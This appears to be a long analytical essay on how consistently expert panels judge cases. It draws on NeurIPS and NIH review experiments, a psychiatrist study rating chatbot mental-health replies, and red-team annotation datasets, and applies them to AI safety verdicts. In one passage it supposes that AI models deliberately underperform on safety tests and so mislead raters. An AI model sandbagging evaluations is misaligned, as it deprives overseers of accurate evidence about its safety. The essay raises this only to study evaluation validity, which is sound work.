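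Labels such as "substantial" also don't show how uncertain an estimate is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of research practice and tests its scoring rubric on published alignment papers. Two coders reached a weighted kappa of 0.79, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. But they had both scored only three papers on eight principles, and they agreed on 20 of the 24 scores (83%). If those scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for percent agreement would run from about 64% to 93%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because eight scores concern each paper and so are not fully independent. Navaie acknowledges that the interval is wide and presents the result only as evidence that a second person can use the rubric.

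### How many unsafe systems would pass?

A developer cares more about how often a panel of a given reliability would release the wrong system than about which adjective describes that reliability. Bartoš and Martinková developed a way to calculate the equivalent error rate for grant and job applications. They treat each score as the applicant's true quality plus a random error, and assume that both are normally distributed. The panel selects the applicants with the highest average scores, and a selection is wrong when the applicant is not truly among the best.

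The same calculation works for safety verdicts. Assume for now that half of the systems are truly unsafe, that the panel fails the half with the lowest scores, and that the ratings are valid, so that random error is the only thing that can go wrong. The correlation between the panel's average score and a system's true safety is then √R, and the general calculation, a double integral, reduces to a short formula:

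chance that an unsafe system passes = 1/2 − arcsin(√R)/π

with the angle in radians. If R is 0, the panel is tossing a coin and half of the unsafe systems pass. If R is 1, none do. A second formula gives the share of systems on which two independent panels of equal reliability would reach opposite verdicts:

disagreement between panels = arccos(R)/π

With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, the results are as follows.

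| Raters per panel | Panel reliability (R) | Unsafe systems that pass | Systems on which two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 32% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 14% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 10% | 14% |

A panel of three would release nearly a quarter of the unsafe systems and hold back the same share of the safe ones, and a second panel of three would reach the opposite verdict in almost a third of cases. Even at a reliability of 0.90, where the top band for the ICC begins, a panel would release one unsafe system in ten. These rates are averages over many decisions, so a panel that judges only a few systems may do much better or worse. A panel of three that judged five unsafe systems would have only about a 27% chance of stopping all five.

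The assumption that safe and unsafe systems are evenly split is the easiest to drop. In the NIH example, reviewers selected 18% of proposals, and Bartoš and Martinková estimate that 39.7% of those selected were not truly in the top 18%. They call this the false positive rate, a name statisticians more often use for the share of proposals outside the top 18% that get selected. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the same estimate applies to the bottom 18%. If 18% of systems were dangerous and a panel as reliable as the NIH reviewers failed the worst-scoring 18%, about 40% of the dangerous systems would pass. With an even split, the same panel would pass about 22% of them.

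Rarer dangers are even harder to catch. If 5% of systems are dangerous and a panel of three, again with a single-rater reliability of 0.30, fails the worst-scoring 5%, about 56% of the dangerous systems pass. Only about 3% of the systems that passed would be dangerous, so a developer could accurately report that figure even though the panel missed more than half of the dangerous systems.

A stricter pass mark would let far fewer dangerous systems through without requiring extra experts. If the same panel failed the worst-scoring 20% of systems, only about 16% of the dangerous ones would pass. However, out of every 100 systems, the developer would hold back about 16 safe ones to stop four of the five dangerous ones. That may well be a good trade-off when the risk is catastrophic.

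The predicted number of mistakes also depends on the bell curve assumption. A panel would make fewer mistakes than the formulas predict if most systems were plainly safe or plainly dangerous, and more if most were close to the pass mark. Bartoš and Martinková note that in their model most errors happen near the pass mark. This is mildly reassuring, because a typical false pass is then a system that only just deserved to fail, but less so if a small shortfall in safety can lead to very large harm.

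The assumption most likely to fail is that the ratings are valid. Bartoš and Martinková say that this is rarely true of real ratings and therefore treat their error rates as a lower bound. A rough extension of the model assumes that raters' average verdict, with all random error removed, has a correlation of 0.7 with actual safety, perhaps because they all trust tests in which some models deliberately underperformed. If half the systems are safe, a panel of three would then pass 32% of the unsafe ones instead of 23%, and a panel of seven would pass 29% instead of 17%. An unlimited number of raters would agree with one another perfectly and still pass 25% of the unsafe systems.

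## Do peer reviewers and grant panels reach the same verdict twice?

The error rates in the previous section come from a model. A direct way to check them is to give the same cases to two separate panels and compare their verdicts. This doubles the work, so it is seldom practical, but a few scientific conferences and research groups have done it. Their results show how consistently qualified people judge the same cases, though it is unclear how far they apply to AI safety panels.

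### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. At least three reviewers normally score each paper from 1 to 10 and discuss it, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%.

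Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the outcomes for the 166 papers that completed the process.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, so Cortes's guess was very close. But they agreed mostly on rejections. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time.

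In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The conference had grown more than fivefold by then, and researchers often complained that reviewing had become noisier. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

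The 23% disagreement rate is about a third lower than chance would produce. The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The corresponding Cohen's kappa is 0.35. For 2014, Beygelzimer and colleagues put the random baseline at 37.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.31.

Even that small improvement may be an artefact, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, all of which count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers (27%), and kappa is 0.31, the same as in 2014. There is no sign that growth made the reviewing noisier, or that anything else made it more consistent.

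The figure of one half is much more certain for 2021 than for 2014, when each committee accepted only about 40 of the papers in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 62% of the papers accepted in 2014 would have been accepted again in a rerun. The 2021 experiment is weaker in another way, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy was doing better. In 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. The conference accepted two of those papers, so these cases explain very few of the 203 disagreements, although authors may have favoured one copy less obviously in other cases.

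Many of the disagreements were mild. The chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline. Area chairs had also noted, when they made their decisions, which ones they would be willing to change. If disagreements over those decisions are counted as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16%.

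Other disagreements were sharp. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. Anyone who saw only one of those committees would have thought the paper was an easy case. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The second committee had then made a factual error that nobody would have noticed without the experiment.

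The result closest to a safety judgment comes from reviewers' decisions to flag papers for a separate ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Because both flagged so few, they gave the same answer for 96% of papers, but kappa is only 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about which papers reviewers should flag.

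### Why a higher bar makes outcomes more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and picks a few for talks, called orals and spotlights. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these categories to estimate what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same share if both chose at random |
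|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual choices, minus borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual choices | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual choices, plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since two people who each pick three papers at random from a hundred will rarely pick the same one. But the committees' advantage over random choice also shrinks as selection gets stricter. The share of reversals was 35% lower than chance would produce at the actual acceptance rate, but only 8% lower for orals and spotlights.

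The bell curve from the previous section explains why. Few papers are outstanding, and many more are slightly less good. When the bar is very high, many papers fall just below it, and any of them can be accepted if its reviewers are generous. Many accepted papers are therefore both good and lucky. Most of these would be less lucky with a second committee and would be rejected.

The model fits the main result well. In 2021 the two committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.586. If scores are normally distributed, that correlation implies that 49% of the accepted papers would change on a rerun at the actual acceptance rate, close to the observed 50.6%. Only 30% would change at an acceptance rate of 50%, and 74% would change at 3.1%, the selection rate for orals and spotlights. The observed figure for orals and spotlights was higher, at 88.8%, probably because committees also chose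 those papers for their appeal to a broad audience. That figure is rough because the committees picked only 29 and 25 papers, with three in common.

Overall disagreement falls as selection becomes stricter. The committees disagreed on only 48 of 882 papers, or 5%, when choosing orals and spotlights, because both selected very few papers. A conference that published only its overall disagreement rate would therefore seem more consistent as it became more selective, even though its choice of papers became closer to random.

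Cortes and Lawrence also used the roughly 6,000 review scores from 2014 to estimate why scores differed. They split the variance into 1.28 for the quality that a paper's reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was (level noise), and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion of a particular paper. Level noise is under a tenth of the total, and half of the rest is opinion that other reviewers did not share.

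They regard their estimate that half of a single reviewer's score reflects shared quality as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores in 2014. But that correlation compares averages of several reviewers' scores, which should correlate more strongly than single scores. If their estimate is right and reviewers err independently, the averages of two panels of three should have a correlation of about 0.75. Their simulation was too optimistic for the same reason, predicting that 63% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a rerun. They point out that chance could explain the gap between this prediction and the 2014 result because the experiment was so small, but the larger one in 2021 found 49%. A more likely explanation is that reviewers on the same committee make some of the same errors, perhaps because they read one another's comments, and the analysis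 would count those shared errors as quality. Working back from the 0.55 gives a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer.

### How grant reviewers turn weaknesses into scores

Studies of grant review have produced even lower figures. At NIH, three assigned reviewers usually read each application, score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and write down its strengths and weaknesses. A panel then discusses the better-scoring half of the applications.

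In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate 25 real NIH grant applications and found no agreement between reviewers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) reports an estimated reliability of zero for the study, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

The written critiques help to explain the result. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the investigators, who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent in turning the number of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from each other. For example, one reviewer might list five weaknesses and give a 2, while another lists five and gives a 5. Each would give a worse score to an application with eight. NIH attaches an adjective to every point on its scale but leaves reviewers to judge the difference between adjectives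 such as "exceptional" and "outstanding". Two reviewers could therefore find the same weaknesses and still give different scores, though in practice they did not agree about the weaknesses either.

A larger study from the same university, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), gives a more precise estimate. It used ratings from 412 scientists who had each reviewed three of 48 applications. Every application received about 26 independent reviews, far more than NIH would collect. The average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. It would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum.

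Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, the person who would lead the project. Three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.29 on that criterion, or 0.35 if only the ranking matters. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers counted past grants and prestigious publications. Reviewers who count the same items will agree, whether or not those counts are relevant to the new project. Assessing the significance of the research takes much more judgment, and reaching a reliability of 0.5 on that criterion would require 21 reviewers, or 17 if only the ranking matters.

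They also counted certain types of words in the critiques, such as praise, criticism and standout adjectives like "remarkable". With three reviewers, the reliability of these counts was close to zero. Each reviewer used similar language from one application to the next, so the counts depended more on the reviewer than on the application. Counting words is a crude method because it ignores context and can miss when two critiques make the same point in different words.

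Evidence from other funders is less bleak. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and fixed their main analysis in advance. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the reliability of an application's average score was 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found similar reliability for a single review, 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund.

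The Norwegian data also suggest that putting every reviewer's scores on a common scale, to correct for harshness and leniency, would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, as with papers at NeurIPS. The 2018 study found that NIH reviewers convert weaknesses into scores differently, which seems to conflict with this result, but most of its reviewers contributed only two ratings. That is too few to tell whether a reviewer was consistently harsh or was reacting to one application.

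Hesselberg and colleagues found that experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average. The researchers had expected the opposite. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people reasonably differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

One large European programme looks like an exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement between reviewers, even before they discussed the applications. Pina and colleagues attribute this partly to the high quality of the applications, but reviewers can give similar scores to similar applications without being able to tell them apart. At the Dam Foundation, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were closer together than at the other three funders, yet the reliability of a single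 review was the lowest, at 0.18.

### Four panels, four different agreements

NIH does not fund applications on first scores alone, so panel discussion could fix the problem. To test this, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, placed 42 experienced NIH reviewers on four mock panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. As at NIH, each panel dropped the applications with the worst first scores and discussed the rest. Most of the reviewers who answered a survey afterwards rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones.

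They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The figures for reviewers on the same panel are averages over the four panels.

| What the measure compares | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on the same panel, all applications | 0.09 | n/a |
| Reviewers on the same panel, discussed applications only | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| Average scores of different panels, all applications | 0.23 | n/a |
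| Average scores of different panels, discussed applications only | −0.01 | −0.05 |

After discussion, the members of each panel largely agreed with one another, but the panels did not agree with each other at all. For example, one panel gave an application called "Abel" a final score of 20, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. Another gave it 29, and a third gave it 50. The fourth panel rated it too poorly to discuss. An applicant who received only the 20, from a panel whose members all seemed convinced, would have had no reason to suspect that other panels had judged the application so differently.

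Agreement between panels, measured by alpha, barely changed after discussion, going from −0.01 to −0.05 on the applications that were discussed. The higher initial alpha of 0.23 also covers the weak applications that panels later dropped, so it can't be compared directly with the −0.05. For the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel average grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale, which suggests that discussion drove panels apart. With so few applications, that result is on the edge of statistical significance.

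The rise to 0.67 also overstates how far people changed their minds. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announced their final scores. Under NIH practice, other members are expected to stay within that range or say openly that they are going outside it, which produces some agreement by itself. Among the assigned reviewers alone, alpha was 0.55, still far higher than before the discussion. It matters for how panels should work whether scores converge because of better information or social pressure, but in either case agreement within a panel is poor evidence that another panel would agree with it.

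### What happens when only strong applications are compared?

Erosheva and colleagues argue that the NIH experiments understate how reliable reviewers are. The experiments included few weak applications, and measured reliability falls when the things rated are nearly alike, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

Reviewer reliability has been measured in two sets of real ratings that cover the full range of grant applications, from best to worst. One set contained 2,076 applications to NIH, and the other contained 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. A single reviewer's rating had a reliability of 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at the institute, while the average of three reviewers' ratings reached 0.61 and 0.64.

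They then recalculated using only the top-ranked applications. In the NIH data, estimated reliability was exactly zero whenever they kept less than the top 69%. When they kept only the lowest-ranked applications instead, reliability rose above zero once they included more than the bottom 45%, so reviewers seem better at telling bad applications from mediocre ones than good ones from excellent ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar asymmetry. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of the weaker cases, but in only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

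The estimate itself may also be too low. When each application has only two or three reviewers, the usual statistical method often estimates reliability as exactly zero even if the true value is somewhat higher. The 2018 study is vulnerable to this, so its confidence interval is more informative than its headline figure. A single-reviewer reliability of 0.14, at the top of the interval, would give a panel of three a reliability of 0.33, which is poor but better than chance.

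The objection is sound, but the demonstration exaggerates it. Erosheva and colleagues selected the "top" applications using the same ratings whose reliability they then measured, so an application could be in that group because its reviewers happened to be generous. Selecting by average score also reduces the differences between applications' averages without reducing the disagreement between reviewers, which pushes the reliability estimate towards zero.

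The applications in the NIH experiments had been through an earlier, separate round of review, which restricts the range less severely. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a panel with a reliability of 0.61 had picked the 18% of applications it scored highest. The reliability of a new single reviewer would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. If the earlier panel had been perfectly reliable, the new reviewer's reliability would fall to about 0.10.

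The experiments also covered a wider range of applications than the top 18%. All the applications eventually won funding, but nine of the 25 in the mock panels were reviewed in early versions that NIH had turned down. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, half of the 48 were early, unfunded versions, including four that the original panels had thought too weak to discuss. Yet the single-reviewer reliability was only 0.08. Each application had about 26 reviewers, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain the low figure.

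Range restriction therefore accounts for much of the gap between 0.34 and 0.08, but probably not all of it. One possible reason for the rest is that real reviewers know who the applicant is, and a famous name can lead them to give similar scores. The experiments replaced the names with invented ones. If so, some of the agreement in real grant review reflects the applicant's reputation instead of the proposed research.

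The objection most weakens the claim that NIH reviewers don't agree about anything. The 2018 reliability estimate of zero doesn't apply to grant review in general, and the estimate that 12 reviewers are needed to reach a reliability of 0.5 is too pessimistic for a full pool of applications. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, two reviewers would be enough.

This problem does not affect the NeurIPS results, because the chairs chose papers at random from all the submissions. In the mock panels, the figures of 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them both come from the same narrow set of discussed applications, so its narrowness cannot explain the difference.

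A funder that can afford only the best tenth of its applications has to choose among strong ones, and reviewers agree little about those, even if range restriction explains why. Erosheva and colleagues accept that this is a problem but don't think the existing data can show what reviewers are capable of. NIH asks reviewers to rate each application on a scale that covers the full range of quality. They might make finer distinctions if NIH asked them to compare the strongest applications directly.

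### Do better scores predict better research?

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree almost perfectly and still choose badly. To check whether NeurIPS reviewers had identified the right papers in 2014, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years.

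Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones.

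This comparison also suffers from range restriction, because the accepted papers all had high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. If scores were equally informative at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to roughly 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual figure is lower by about twice its margin of statistical error, so the paper's conclusion is probably right, but the contrast is smaller than it looks.

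How well reviewers' answers predicted citations also depended on what the organisers asked. Reviewers answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether a paper could have a major impact, and for accepted papers the answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. The overall score combines originality, rigour, clarity and importance, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each.

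For grants, two analyses of largely the same NIH records reach different conclusions. *Does peer review choose the best science?* is an annotated edition of one of them, a 2015 paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 funded grants and found that panel scores add information beyond an applicant's track record. Among applicants with similar records, those with better scores went on to produce more publications, citations and patents. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

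In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants that had ranked in the top 20% and found that, within that group, scores were a poor guide to which projects would be productive.

Both findings can be true. An average difference of 15% is easy to detect in a hundred thousand grants, but it helps little in choosing between two applications, because productivity varies widely among grants with the same score. Fang and colleagues also looked at a narrower range of scores, but it is the range in which NIH now makes its decisions. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". That seems fair for applications that are already good.

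Poor reliability only partly explains why scores correlate so weakly with later success. An average score with a reliability of 0.61 could in principle have a correlation of up to 0.78 with it, far above anything these studies found. Citations are also a flawed measure of success. Papers on fashionable topics get more of them, and a reviewer may be right to accept a careful paper that few people cite. And grant studies can follow only the projects that received money, so they miss most of the benefit if panels help mainly by screening out bad research.

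Since committees will make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence would prefer the mistakes to vary. If every committee had the same prejudice against a type of paper, those papers would never be accepted anywhere, whereas inconsistent committees give them another chance. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 427 later appeared in other conferences or journals. The argument for varied mistakes works for research papers because a rejected author can try again, and because wrongly accepting a paper does fairly little harm.

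## How far do experts agree when they rate AI systems?

Studies of peer review are only indirect evidence of how experts would judge an AI system. A few research teams have measured agreement directly by having several people separately rate the same AI outputs or test cases. There is much less of this evidence than there is on papers and grants, and most of it concerns chatbot replies.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

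The most detailed study is about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Four language models wrote 90 replies each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then rated every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. On the two harm factors, a 5 means no harm.

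| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
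| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranges from 0.087 to 0.295, which is similar to or lower than that of a single review in the Norwegian grant data. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raises reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556. The harm scores suggest that few replies were dangerous, and so little variation between replies lowers measured reliability. But that can't explain why the psychiatrists' average scores differ by more than a point on boundaries and on empathy.

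The experts disagreed more about some topics than others. For replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, the average distance between a rating and the mean of the three ratings was 0.598 points. It was 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of ten categories. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although disagreement about hallucinations was slightly higher in their own data, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but comparing two categories from near opposite ends of the ranking makes a significant result more likely. The gap is also only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The direction is still worrying, because a developer would want experts to agree most where a bad reply could lead to a death.

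Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to replies that avoided doing so. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. For boundaries, A only needed a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

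### Is this principled disagreement or noise?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied different but defensible standards and that better measurement would not make them agree. Nina Vasan, a co-author, calls the disagreement "structural, not just noise" in Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

They use "noise" to mean random error, which is narrower than Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's sense. In the wider sense, a gap between A and C that is a matter of principle to the psychiatrists can still be noise to a developer who needs one consistent answer. The distinction matters in practice because having more people rate each reply reduces random error, but a disagreement about standards lasts until somebody chooses a standard.

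The evidence that the experts disagreed on principle is strongest for their ratings of boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. C's rule would produce these scores if chatbots rarely mention that they aren't professionals. Random error would not produce such a regular pattern.

A difference in severity between raters is enough to make alpha negative, so the negative value here doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. If two raters gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them had ranked any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that differences in severity account for about two-thirds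 of the variation in boundaries scores, and that the ICC would be around 0.25 to 0.3 without them. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so the researchers' observation that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4 shows very little.

The rubric may have caused part of the disagreement. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that suggests seeing a doctor, offers no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so C could reasonably give it a 2 and A a 4. The researchers say that C's scores reflect a stance and not confusion about the rubric. That is probably true, but the gap in the rubric allowed the stance to decide the score.

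The researchers' account fits the harm scores less well than they suggest. On their scale, a high score means little danger, so C, who gave the highest scores, saw the least danger in the replies. B saw the most, and A, who put safety first, was in between. The researchers read C's high scores the opposite way, as a sign that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists may have formed one impression of how risky a reply was and recorded it twice.

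The interviews are also weaker evidence than they might appear, because the researchers held them after the ratings to look for explanations of disagreements they had already found. Any three psychiatrists will differ in training and outlook, so it is easy to find a difference that seems to explain the scores. The researchers' conclusion is convincing for boundaries and plausible for empathy, but the study doesn't establish it for the other six factors.

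### What would a second rating show?

Three raters are enough to show that qualified people with a shared rubric can disagree badly, but too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and want other panels to repeat it. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were many replies, and they don't account for how the results would vary with different psychiatrists. On boundaries, A and B were only 0.28 points apart on average, so if someone like B had replaced C, the study might have found a modest difference on that factor instead of a large one.

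When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at an American Psychiatric Association meeting, the group split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford. The original three were therefore probably not unusual. But psychiatrists who were each unsure would also split evenly, so the poll doesn't show that they hold firm, opposing views.

Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how closely any of them would agree with their own earlier ratings. A small follow-up could measure this by having the same three people rate 60 of the replies again, in shuffled order, some weeks later. Suppose that two different psychiatrists' scores correlate at 0.3 and one psychiatrist's first and second scores correlate at 0.8. Leaving aside how harshly each one rates overall, 30% of the variation would then be common to all the psychiatrists, 50% would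 be each one's settled opinion of particular replies, and 20% would be noise from one occasion to the next. If the second correlation were only 0.4, settled opinion would account for 10% and occasion noise for 60%, and the explanation based on clinical philosophies would look badly overstated.

Researchers have already used this design for software security. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examines the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating the severity of security flaws. One expert the researchers consulted had scored the same flaw differently on two occasions, with no new information. They therefore asked evaluators to reassess flaws nine months after first scoring them. Nine months is long enough for people to forget their earlier answers, but also to change their minds for good reasons. A gap of a few weeks might make it easier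 to distinguish inconsistent scoring from justified changes of mind.

A person can misread a rubric the same way twice, so a stable difference between experts may not be a principled one. A stronger test would check whether an expert's outlook predicts their scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they start rating. With several psychiatrists of each outlook, researchers could check whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest. The original study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the effect of outlook can't be separated from that person's habits.

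### Do raters agree about red-team findings?

Raters also differ in how they judge red-team findings. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 dialogues in which people tried to make a chatbot break its content rules. Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken". Medical professionals rated the medical dialogues, and members of the targeted group usually rated attacks on that group.

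Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50. It was 0.47 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, so the annotators disagreed about whether a violation had happened, not only about how sure they were. Their written explanations show that some had read the instructions differently. For example, they disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules, and whether a chatbot was at fault if the attacker had tricked it.

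This kind of disagreement is hard to avoid when the definition of harm is a choice. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that these practitioners construct "harmfulness" through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics. If so, an agreement figure measures how consistently raters apply one definition, and a team with a different definition might get a very different figure.

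Weidinger and colleagues also found that annotators from the targeted group judged that a dialogue broke the hate speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other annotators. Because this comparison includes many people on each side, it is better evidence of a settled difference in outlook than a study with one person per outlook. In DICES, an earlier dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, raters' demographic backgrounds also helped to predict how they would judge the safety of chatbot conversations.

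When two annotators in the 2024 study gave ratings at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read their reasons and gave a separate verdict. Arbitrators often wrote thoughtful explanations, but each dialogue had only one, so the study can't show whether another arbitrator would have reached the same verdict.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) uses DICES to study how to balance the number of raters against the number of items so that tests for differences give reproducible results. On one measure of error, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 if the analysis ignored how each person rated other conversations, and 100 if it took this into account. The number rises because a harsh rater is harsh on every conversation, so that person's errors don't cancel out. This result comes from a particular kind of statistical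 test and isn't a target for expert panels, but three raters look very few by comparison.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a more relevant estimate for the psychiatrists. One psychiatrist's scores, with all eight factors pooled, had a reliability of 0.269. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists, or 42 for boundaries alone. Kiana Jafari, the study's first author, told Stanford that averaging wouldn't reach the ground truth even with 1,000 experts. That may be right about validity, since the average could correspond to a standard that nobody holds. The average would still be reliable, because a second group of 1,000 psychiatrists would produce almost exactly the same one.

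### Higher agreement on test cases

Experts sometimes agree closely. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, wrote 909 cases to test whether AI video generators can anticipate physical accidents, such as hot oil splattering when a robot drops frozen food into it. Three certified safety experts, each with 8 to 15 years of experience, checked 300 of the cases against the accident reports and safety guidance they were based on. They judged whether each case gave the video generator enough information, whether the expected accident was physically justified, and whether its stated severity was right.

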